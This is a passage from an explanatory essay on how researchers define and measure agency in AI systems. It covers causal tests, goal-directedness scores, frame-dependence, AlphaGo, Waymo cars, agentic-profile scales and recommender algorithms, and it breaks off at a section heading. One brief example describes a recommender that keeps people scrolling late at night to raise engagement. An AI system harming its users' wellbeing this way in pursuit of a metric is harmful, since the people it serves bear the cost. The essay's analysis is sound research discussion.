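- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

"Discovering Agents" identifies the first of these as the most likely to cause trouble. If a robot assists a person and has exactly the same goal, the algorithms group all the decisions together and report one agent instead of two. The algorithms also fail if two agents can each affect only the other's utility, and may then miss one of the agents.

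The algorithms also assume that agents always choose what is best for them, which no real mouse does. Under weaker assumptions, they still find every decision but may also label other things as decisions. Even then, the experimenter must make a change that alters the best policy, the outcome must matter enough to the agent, and the agent must be able to respond. If a real system fails to adapt, it may not be an agent, the experimenter may have tried the wrong change, or the system may not have detected the change.

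MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the original test, raised further objections to it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The test does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithms find an agent only when they are included. The algorithms also give a yes-or-no answer, whereas agency seems to come in degrees, and MacDermott and colleagues considered them too theoretical to apply in practice.

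Their alternative is a score for how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random. In their version of the example, there is no ice and the mouse knows where the cheese is. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that does so half the time scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because missing it every time is just as unlikely to happen by chance. No system can score above zero for an outcome it cannot affect.

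When MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach in a larger grid, by widening the target from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More policies did well, so doing well was weaker evidence that the system was aiming at the target. Researchers have also begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, for example in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

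### Agents and devices

The idea of judging goals by how well they predict behaviour comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In what he calls the physical stance, we predict a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works at all.

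Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if we describe it by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it tries to achieve. They consider the thermostat a close call because "if the temperature is below the target, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the target". For a neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the device description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the agent description is that it wants to win.

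The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which specifies how to update probabilities when evidence comes in. An observer starts with a collection of device hypotheses and a collection of agent hypotheses, and gives each collection a probability of one half. The observer then watches the system and works out how probable its behaviour was under each collection:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the agent hypotheses, and D is the same for the device hypotheses.

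The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Orseau and colleagues. Suppose the observer compares one device hypothesis with one agent hypothesis. The device moves right with probability 0.9 and makes each of the three other moves with probability 0.1/3. The agent is heading for a balloon six squares to its right and takes each step of its route with probability 0.9. Six moves to the right have a probability of 0.9^6, or about 0.53, under both hypotheses, so seeing them doesn't help the observer tell which is true. Now suppose a wall is in the way, so that the agent's route is one step up, six to the right and one down. The six moves to the right are still equally likely under both hypotheses, but the steps up and down each have a probability of 0.9 under the agent hypothesis and 0.1/3 under the device hypothesis, a ratio of 27 to 1. If the triangle takes the detour,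 the odds in favour of an agent are therefore multiplied by 27 × 27, or 729.

The result depends heavily on which devices the observer considers. If the observer includes a device that makes exactly these two turns, and assigns it a tenth of the total weight on device hypotheses, the odds in favour of an agent fall from 729:1 to about 10:1.

Orseau and colleagues used much larger collections. In their experiments, a yellow triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which could be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. This allows 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24, or roughly 10^14, sets of fixed responses. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and usually, though not always, took a best step towards it. These are the results for six paths:

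| Path of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 1.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

Rounding hides some large differences. The odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to 1 for the straight path and about 98,000 to 1 for the inefficient one. The inefficient path gave the observer more evidence because it was longer and the balloon was harder to reach, so the higher odds don't mean that its triangle was more of an agent. For the triangle that followed the walls, a rule about turning when there is a wall in front explains the path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

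The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. If each agent had been limited to a single goal, the device hypotheses would have been far more probable. Both collections of hypotheses predicted the random path less well than assuming that all four moves were equally likely at every step. The 0.92 probability of a device therefore means only that the device hypotheses predicted that path better than the agent hypotheses did.

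One could try to remove the observer's influence by including every device that a computer could simulate and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. But some of those programs take a goal, work out the best way to achieve it and act accordingly, so every agent is also on the list of devices. An agent's description as a device is then longer than its description as an agent by at most a fixed amount, the length of the program that works out how to achieve the goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. The difficulty arises because every artificial agent runs on an algorithm. In this test, an agent is a system whose algorithm is easier to describe by its goal than by its responses.

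### What a system does and what it would do

Kenton and colleagues have two criticisms of this approach. First, when a system has very few options, such as a single choice between left and right, any description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it, but a mouse in such a simple world can still show that it is an agent by changing direction when the cheese moves. Second, the calculation is based only on what a system actually does, so it may count a system as an agent when its behaviour is right by accident, as with the rock in the pipe.

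A toy car that plays back a recorded route is a clearer example of this than the rock. "It stays where it is" is a good device description of a rock, so the calculation would hardly favour an agent. If the car's recording happens to lead around a wall to a balloon, an observer with the two hypotheses from the illustration will be almost certain that the car is an agent. But if someone moves the wall into the recorded route, the car will drive into it.

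This was true of the triangle experiments, where the experimenters chose every move and the triangle had no goal and no program for finding balloons. Orseau and colleagues might reply that they never claimed to detect what is inside a system. They describe the probability as subjective, and it concerns which description best explains the behaviour so far. The agent description is a good one for a triangle controlled by a person who wants it to reach a balloon. Kenton and colleagues could agree, as long as the person counts as part of the system.

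The two tests disagree about a frozen policy, such as the network in AlphaGo. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it, because "it wants to win" is such a short explanation of its moves. On the causal definition it generally isn't an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if the rules were reversed so that the winner lost. Assuming that the network is trying to win is a good way to predict its next move in an ordinary game. The assumption would fail badly under the reversed rules, and only the causal test could have identified that problem in advance.

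The causal test is more informative, but the observer has to be able to change the world and let the system respond, which is easy in a simulation and often impossible with a system already in use. The test by Orseau and colleagues needs only a record of what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their score, which can change when the system meets new situations, and they suggest also computing it under deliberate changes to the environment.

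### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They divide the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses. In their view, an observer has to make a choice before judging any of these.

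The boundary is the most familiar case. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program can enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers. The choice matters because the best policy can depend on it.

Abel and colleagues rely on the causal test to identify the source of action, but its results depend on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If a model of the mouse includes its position but leaves out its choice of direction, the algorithms will label the position as the decision. If the model leaves out the cheese, they will label the position as the goal.

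The number of agents in a system, and their goals, can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that chooses actions using those predictions. A detailed model treats these as two agents, because the actor's goal is a high rating from the critic and the critic's goal is accurate prediction. A method for analysing single agents suggests that neither part has any incentive to influence the outside world. Yet the program as a whole clearly acts to bring about states with high reward. A coarser model that leaves out the critic has one agent with exactly this goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proved that the coarser model is a faithful simplification of the detailed one, so both are correct. A safety analyst who used only the detailed model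 could easily miss the program's overall goal.

The goal condition is the most permissive of the four. One could describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of "convincing all observers that it is a rock". Some principle has to separate meaningful goals from these, and Abel and colleagues argue that the behaviour itself does not supply one. Adaptation raises the same difficulty. A frozen policy does different things in different situations, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if adapting requires a different response when the same situation comes up again.

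In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly conclude that measures such as the one MacDermott and colleagues proposed show how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. A mouse that moves at random then does as well as one trying to reach the hole, so whether a mouse has that goal depends on how one sets up the model. Ordinary goals are also hard to identify. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and what it does next would depend on which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard still consider such measures useful if researchers state their assumptions.

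McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) made the point about goals mathematically precise in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They study "as-if" agency, or what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether true agency requires anything more. An observer imagines a world that the system believes it is in and an event that counts as success. This interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of success in the imagined world, which need not resemble the real one.

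They proved that every system has at least one such interpretation. If the system's behaviour involves no chance, at least one interpretation makes that behaviour the only best choice. In the proof, the observer supposes the system believes that doing anything other than what it actually does would make success impossible. The clockwork mouse goes right because it "believes" that a single step to the left would end all hope of success. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues question Orseau and colleagues' assumption that behaviour can, at least in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

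The comparison of agents and devices may still be useful, but this result means that Orseau and colleagues' test works only because someone has limited the goals and beliefs it may consider. They considered four possible goals in a grid that they knew, so the clockwork mouse's strange belief would not have been among the options. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot rank one interpretation above another, although such ranking is an important part of Dennett's idea. They suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour with a belief like the clockwork mouse's will never be very useful.

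### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if these choices were arbitrary, agency would be a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes looking instead for a kind of information processing that every agent must be capable of but simpler systems are not.

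But a property can depend on a frame and still be objective once someone has specified the frame. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving quickly relative to the track. The two verdicts on the thermostat are compatible in the same way. A householder replacing the heater with an air conditioner needs to know whether the thermostat on the wall will adapt, and it will not. A manufacturer planning a new model for air conditioners includes its own designers in the system, and they will adapt.

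Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, but Abel and colleagues do not yet have a mathematical definition of a frame for agency, or a formal proof that agency depends on one. They describe both as future work. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026), which invites mathematicians to work in the field, still presented "What is an agent?" as an open problem that requires precise definitions of goals and beliefs.

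Some frames are also better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise that a model should contain only variables that someone could clearly measure and change, and that no variable's value should rule out a value of another by definition. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, restrict the choice by looking at the system's internal states. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of those states as beliefs. Each time the system receives new information, its state must change so that the beliefs update according to Bayes' rule. This requirement excludes many interpretations, but it doesn't ensure that the beliefs are true.

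Abel and colleagues also mention choosing the frame that predicts or explains the most. This is essentially Dennett's criterion, and it handles the absurd cases well. Supposing that a rock wants to convince people it is a rock adds no predictions to those of physics. But if we suppose that a mouse wants cheese, we can predict that it will turn left when the cheese moves, and that it will aim left when the ice gets bad enough. Someone who had only listed its past movements could not have predicted either. The choice of frame is therefore not arbitrary in these cases, though no rule yet settles it in general.

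Cases are harder when two frames are both reasonable and someone has a stake in the result. A company could truthfully report that its frozen policy failed the causal test for agency, without mentioning that the policy together with its training process would have passed. Readers of such a report need to know which system the company tested and which changes to the world it tried.

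## AlphaGo and driverless cars: narrow systems that act on their own

AlphaGo plays Go, and a Waymo car drives people around cities. AI researchers call such systems narrow because each does only one task or family of tasks. Yet both make long series of decisions that no person checks, often in situations their designers never saw. They therefore help us decide whether a system needs a wide range of abilities to count as an agent.

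### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses neural networks to decide which continuations to examine. The networks receive the board as a 19 × 19 image, along with information such as the recent moves. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position.

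AlphaGo then simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, AlphaGo keeps choosing the move with the highest Q + u until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
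2. It evaluates the new position by averaging two results: the value network's estimate, and the outcome when a faster but cruder policy plays the game to the end.
3. It updates Q and N for every move on the path.

The bonus stops the search from spending all its time on one promising move. For example, a move with P = 0.4 that AlphaGo has tried nine times gets a bonus proportional to 0.04, while an untried move with P = 0.1 gets one proportional to 0.1. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

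DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Its reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end, so nobody had to specify which moves were good. Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov and that OpenAI has described as an earlier agentic system, instead evaluated positions with a function that people had written by hand. AlphaGo is more autonomous than Deep Blue in Russell and Norvig's stronger sense of autonomy, which depends on how far a system's own experience determines its behaviour.

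AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing one of the system's moves against Lee at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities, but he changed his mind when he saw this move. The move did come from calculating probabilities, so surprising an expert does not show that a system is more than an algorithm.

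AlphaGo could not see or touch the board in its match against Lee. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Aja Huang of DeepMind transferred the moves to and from the real board. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to sense and act for itself, so whether AlphaGo met their definition would depend on what counts as its environment. AlphaGo needed no help if its environment was the game as a computer represents it, but Huang did all the sensing and acting if it was the physical board.

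### How a Waymo car drives

Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, operates driverless taxis equipped with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that process this information. One combines the data from all the sensors to identify objects quickly. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car.

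The other component is slower and handles rare situations that require background knowledge. It is a model that works with images and language, which Waymo trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, this component can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lane is clear.

The system then predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate layer of software checks this path. The passenger specifies a destination, and the car works out when to change lanes, how fast to go and when to give way. Waymo trains the system partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and tests improved versions before putting them on the road. Under the causal definition from Kenton and colleagues, the car may therefore be an agent only in combination with this training process.

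Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the cars can also send questions to remote staff, and can use or reject the advice they receive. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the staff helped cars for every minute of their shifts, they would average less than two minutes per ride. They therefore cannot be directing most of the driving, but a short answer can still determine what a car does.

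On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car sent a query to remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus. There was no crash, but the car's original decision to stop had been correct.

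### Four scales

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind have proposed a way to compare systems as different as these. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score each system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted the levels of autonomy from the car industry's scale of driving automation. These are the levels for three of the scales:

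| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task automatically; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
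| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it in others | Balances and orders many subgoals, which may be difficult in themselves | Works in most domains of human cognitive tasks |
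| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Can also generate goals of its own without limit and interpret underspecified ones | Can do all human cognitive tasks |

A higher score is not always better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless people can fully contain a system's effects, have reliably aligned it with their aims and have kept its capabilities very limited.

Efficacy is a system's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. The efficacy score combines how much the system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. A system's impact is constrained if its effects are local, temporary and limited in scope, intermediate if they are substantial and lasting, and comprehensive if it comes close to controlling the whole environment. The environment can be simulated, like a computer game, or physical. Mediated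 environments fall between the two. In them, a system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it.

| Environment | Can only observe | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Once a system can do more than observe, each step down or to the right adds one point. A system with constrained impact in the physical world therefore gets the same score as one with intermediate impact in a mediated environment. To measure impact more precisely, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment, a system's capacity to influence what it will sense in the future. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would count values below 0.33 as constrained and values of 0.67 or more as comprehensive. This turns one of Franklin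 and Graesser's yes-or-no conditions, that an agent's actions affect what it senses later, into a matter of degree.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the matrix is only a rough guide. A thermostat has a constrained impact in a physical environment, so it would apparently get E.3, a high level for a device that can only switch the heating on and off. Some systems also fit none of the three environments. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention an AI financial adviser that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. The market is not a simulation, no person has to act on the adviser's output, and the adviser does not handle physical objects.

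### Four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the scales to create "agentic profiles" of AlphaGo, a Waymo car and two language models that are now old, ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
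| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |

AlphaGo gets A.3 because it chooses its moves without oversight, while people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. Its efficacy is low because it can affect only the outcome of a game and cannot change the rules. Its only goal is to maximise its probability of winning, and it can only play Go.

The Waymo car scores higher on every scale. It acts directly on the physical world, where its mistakes may be irreversible, and it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route and obeys traffic rules. It gets only G.2 for generality because all of these tasks are part of driving, even though one of its components draws on Gemini's general knowledge.

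ChatGPT-3.5 can translate, give advice and write code, so it is more general than the car. But it needs a person to start each task and check the result, and it can affect the outside world only through the people who read its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could use tools such as a web browser and carry out longer sequences of actions without direct supervision, which is why it scores higher on the first three scales.

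These scores are judgements, and some are debatable. AlphaGo scores lower than ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity, even though AlphaGo plans many moves ahead and ChatGPT-3.5 had no separate reasoning process for breaking down complicated requests. The scale mainly reflects how many parts a goal has, and winning at Go counts as a single goal however hard it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest approximating goal complexity by the number of steps in a plan, which could reverse this ranking.

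The car's A.4 rating is also open to question. In Austin, the car relied on a person for a critical decision, which fits the scale's description of A.3. One could also say that it drives independently in ordinary circumstances and gets human oversight in unusual ones, which fits A.4. It would help to know how often the cars ask for help and what they ask about. In 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies the first question, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to answer.

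Even if the car's score fell to A.3, it would still outrank the chatbot in autonomy and efficacy while being less general.

### The case for a broad definition

Agency and generality can therefore vary separately. Four hand-picked systems cannot show how closely the two are related across AI, but one clear exception is enough to show that a narrow system can act on its own to a high degree. Judging agency by generality would exclude the driverless car and overstate how agentic the chatbot is.

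Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not quite draw this conclusion. They describe AI agents as systems that act "across multiple domains", which AlphaGo does not do, and they call their four cases agents or "proto-agents". They also treat generality as a core property of agency, though they concede that not all seven definitions they survey include it explicitly. But their own profiles are a good reason to leave generality out of the definition and report it separately.

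A broad definition also lets people compare different technologies and apply lessons from one to another. For example, the autonomy scale began with cars, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel extended it to chatbots and game-playing programs. They suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. That advice applies whether the system drives a car or books flights. The lesson of the Austin incident also applies beyond cars, because any agent that asks people for help can get a wrong answer and act on it.

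The strongest reason for a broad definition is that a system's risk depends on what it can do in its setting, not on the technology it uses. A medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a doctor is much less dangerous than one that administers treatment through connected devices, even if the underlying model is the same. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, similarly distinguishes an agent's tools, which determine the actions available to it, from its autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured it. A developer can therefore change a system's profile without changing the model, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing systems regularly.

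Other researchers have begun to use the scales. For instance, *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses all four dimensions to describe agents based on language models.

These advantages come from the scales and not from the word "agent", since a regulator could score a chatbot, a car and a thermostat on all four without calling any of them an agent. But the word still matters because labels often determine which systems people examine. If a safety guideline applied only to "agents" and its definition required a language model, nobody would have to score the car.

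### Bent's minimum requirements

Bent argues that the word now covers so many things that it hinders research and policy. Companies add to the confusion by defining agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would fit a driverless taxi. It also quotes Anthropic's, which requires language models that direct their own processes and tool use, and so would exclude both the taxi and AlphaGo.

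Researchers who test "agents" may be testing different abilities, so others cannot easily compare or reproduce their results. Lassiter and Bent also cite a study in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they were unsure how far it would go. A standard definition might help researchers more than it would help these users, who needed to know what a particular product would do.

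Bent's remedy is the same three minimum requirements that excluded Russell and Norvig's clock. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through plans of several steps, and keep a lasting record of the environment's state, which Bent calls state awareness. Under the second requirement, an agent's goals should also adapt to the environment "rather than having fixed optimization targets", which matters for AlphaGo.

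A system that meets all three is then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Temporal coherence means using memory to operate consistently over time. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which reviewed 21 works on the subject, found the term "temporal coherence" only in Bent's paper, though other researchers discuss memory under different names. Bent calls the combined result "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency".

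A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent under Bent's framework. Bent rates its temporal coherence as intermediate because it stores maps and remembers where its charger is, and its autonomy as intermediate because it can work for long periods and recover from simple errors. It is at the threshold for environmental interaction and goals, and it is weakest in learning. Generality is not one of the five dimensions, so a system that does a single job can be an agent under this framework too. Bent and the defenders of a broad definition agree that narrow systems can qualify, but disagree about whether there should be a minimum.

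A simple thermostat does not meet the definition. It has a measurable effect on the room, though arguably not a lasting one, since the room cools again when the heating goes off. It does not plan, its target stays at 20 degrees until someone changes it, and it keeps no record of past temperatures. A smart thermostat that stored its users' preferences would do better on state awareness, and Bent uses a smart home with this ability to illustrate the threshold level of temporal coherence. But to qualify as an agent, the smart thermostat would still need to plan, for example by working out when to start heating a cold house so that it is warm by seven.

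AlphaGo is harder to classify. Bent allows abstract environments such as spaces of mathematical theorems, so a game of Go presumably counts, and each stone changes the position for the rest of the game. AlphaGo uses recent moves as well as the current position, so it has some state awareness within a game, and it plans many moves ahead. But its optimisation target is fixed, because a win is always worth +1 and a loss −1, so the ban on fixed targets, taken literally, excludes it.

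This reading would exclude much more than AlphaGo. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually choose a reward function and keep it fixed while the system learns, so many systems that the field has called agents for decades would not qualify as agents.

Bent may intend something weaker. One example of threshold goal-directed behaviour is an inventory system that keeps its main goal but adapts its approach when storage space runs short or an urgent order arrives. AlphaGo also adapts its plans to an opponent's moves while keeping the same goal. The vacuum cleaner's single objective seems as fixed as AlphaGo's goal of winning. Both systems qualify if an agent only has to adapt its plans, but if its ultimate goal has to change, it is hard to see how the vacuum cleaner could qualify.

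If AlphaGo qualifies, its ratings would probably be low. It chooses from a predefined set of actions and has one objective. It also learned in separate training sessions, which is how Bent describes learning at the threshold level.

### The costs of a wide term and of a threshold

The main drawback of a broad term is that it conveys very little on its own. If thermostats are agents, a company that advertises "an AI agent" has said almost nothing about its product. A benchmark for "agents" could test memory in one system and tool use in another, and readers might assume the results were comparable. People who defend the broad definition can avoid most of these problems by publishing a profile whenever they call a system an agent, but many people will use the word without one.

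The advantage of a threshold is that anyone told that a system met Bent's requirements would know that it plans, keeps track of its environment and changes it. But people would have to agree on what counts as a plan or a lasting effect, and AlphaGo shows that experts could apply the same sentence and reach different conclusions. Bent accepts that one system may meet the threshold while another with a similar design does not, because of details in how they were built or deployed. If legal duties depended on the threshold, companies would have a reason to adjust those details.

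Whether a system counts as an agent is also a poor guide to how risky it is. A trading program that only maximised a fixed measure of profit would fail the strict version of the test, but it could lose millions of dollars in seconds. A robot vacuum cleaner passes the test and is mostly harmless. Comparing the efficacy of the two systems would be more useful for deciding which needs closer supervision than asking whether they are agents.

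The wide definition is therefore better for comparing systems, provided that it comes with a profile. A threshold is more useful for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include a system in a benchmark, and where to set it depends on the decision. Bent's most practical recommendation, that researchers specify which dimensions they are studying and to what degree, works with either approach. For the Waymo car, that would mean publishing how often it requests help.

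## Recommendation algorithms: following instructions or acting on people?

People readily say that a driverless car acts, because it moves. A recommendation algorithm only chooses which posts, songs or videos someone sees next, so it is easier to think of as a set of rules that a company applies. Chan and colleagues quote a description of an algorithm as "basically instructions fed to a computer". If that is right, whoever writes the instructions seems to control the result. Johnson and Verdicchio similarly write in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017) that the behaviour of such artefacts "is in the control of the humans that design them".

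### From prediction to feedback

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the recommender of one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day. The system builds it in four steps:

1. It narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates.
2. It predicts how the user would respond to each one, for example how long they would watch and whether they would like or share it. The predictions depend on the video, on circumstances such as the time of day, and on the user's "embedding", a long list of numbers that summarises the tastes the system has inferred from past behaviour.
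3. It combines these predictions into a score and sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores to the user's phone.
4. It records what the user does and learns from it, which changes later predictions.

The company sets the weights in the score according to its business goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video gets 1 point per expected minute of viewing and 2 points per expected like. A video with 0.5 expected minutes and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.7, and ranks above a second video with 0.6 expected minutes and a 2% chance, which scores 0.64. If the company halves the weight on likes, the scores become 0.6 and 0.62, and the second video ranks higher.

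Nobody writes the predictions by hand, but an engineer could freeze the system and retrace the arithmetic that put any given video in a feed. So far, "instructions fed to a computer" is a fair description, even though the feed already affects people.

Saying that a recommender follows instructions is still true when it learns from people's responses, since learning also follows instructions, but the description is no longer adequate. What people watch today depends on what the system showed them and affects what it will show them next month. Someone with the complete code could not work out next month's feed without also knowing how people would react in the meantime. The company still controls the recommender in that it can change the weights or switch it off, but it has not decided what each person will see.

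### Four characteristics of more agentic systems

Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency matter most in combination. The table applies them to two kinds of recommender. One ranks items with a click predictor that its developers trained once and did not update. The other uses reinforcement learning to keep people engaged over a long period.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Click predictor trained once | Reinforcement learning on long-run engagement |
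|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can achieve a goal without anyone specifying how | Some: it finds its own cues, but its task is to estimate one number | High: any sequence of items that keeps people engaged will do |
| Directness of impact | How far it affects the world without a human stepping in | Low if an editor reads the estimates, high if software shows the top items automatically | High |
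| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a measurable objective | Some: accurate prediction, or the next click if software ranks by it | High: total engagement |
| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead | None: it treats each click separately | High: an item can be worth showing for what the user will do weeks later |

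The Chinese app seems to fall between the two, since it keeps learning but scores each video by the immediate response. Long-run systems are also in use. Chan and colleagues reported in 2023 that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning.

A recommender affects the person who watches the videos it recommends, and that person does not supervise it. In the Chinese app, each swipe brings up whichever video the system has put next. So the fact that a person has to watch the video doesn't mean that the system never affects the world directly.

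Chan and colleagues link autonomy mainly to directness of impact, so a system can be autonomous without being an agent. They think this is true of factory robots, which they don't count as agents because the robots affect only the product. This reason is not very convincing, because AlphaGo affects only a game of Go, yet they cite its play against Lee Sedol as evidence of what more agentic systems can do. A better reason, which their list supplies, is that engineers usually tell a factory robot exactly which movements to make.

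Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from bugs, which earlier writers had identified as one way designers lose control of software. A recommender that shows someone the same video twenty times because of a coding error has a bug. One that keeps people up at night because tired people scroll for longer is doing what its designers asked, but by a method they did not choose, so there is no coding error to correct.

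### Optimising a model of the user

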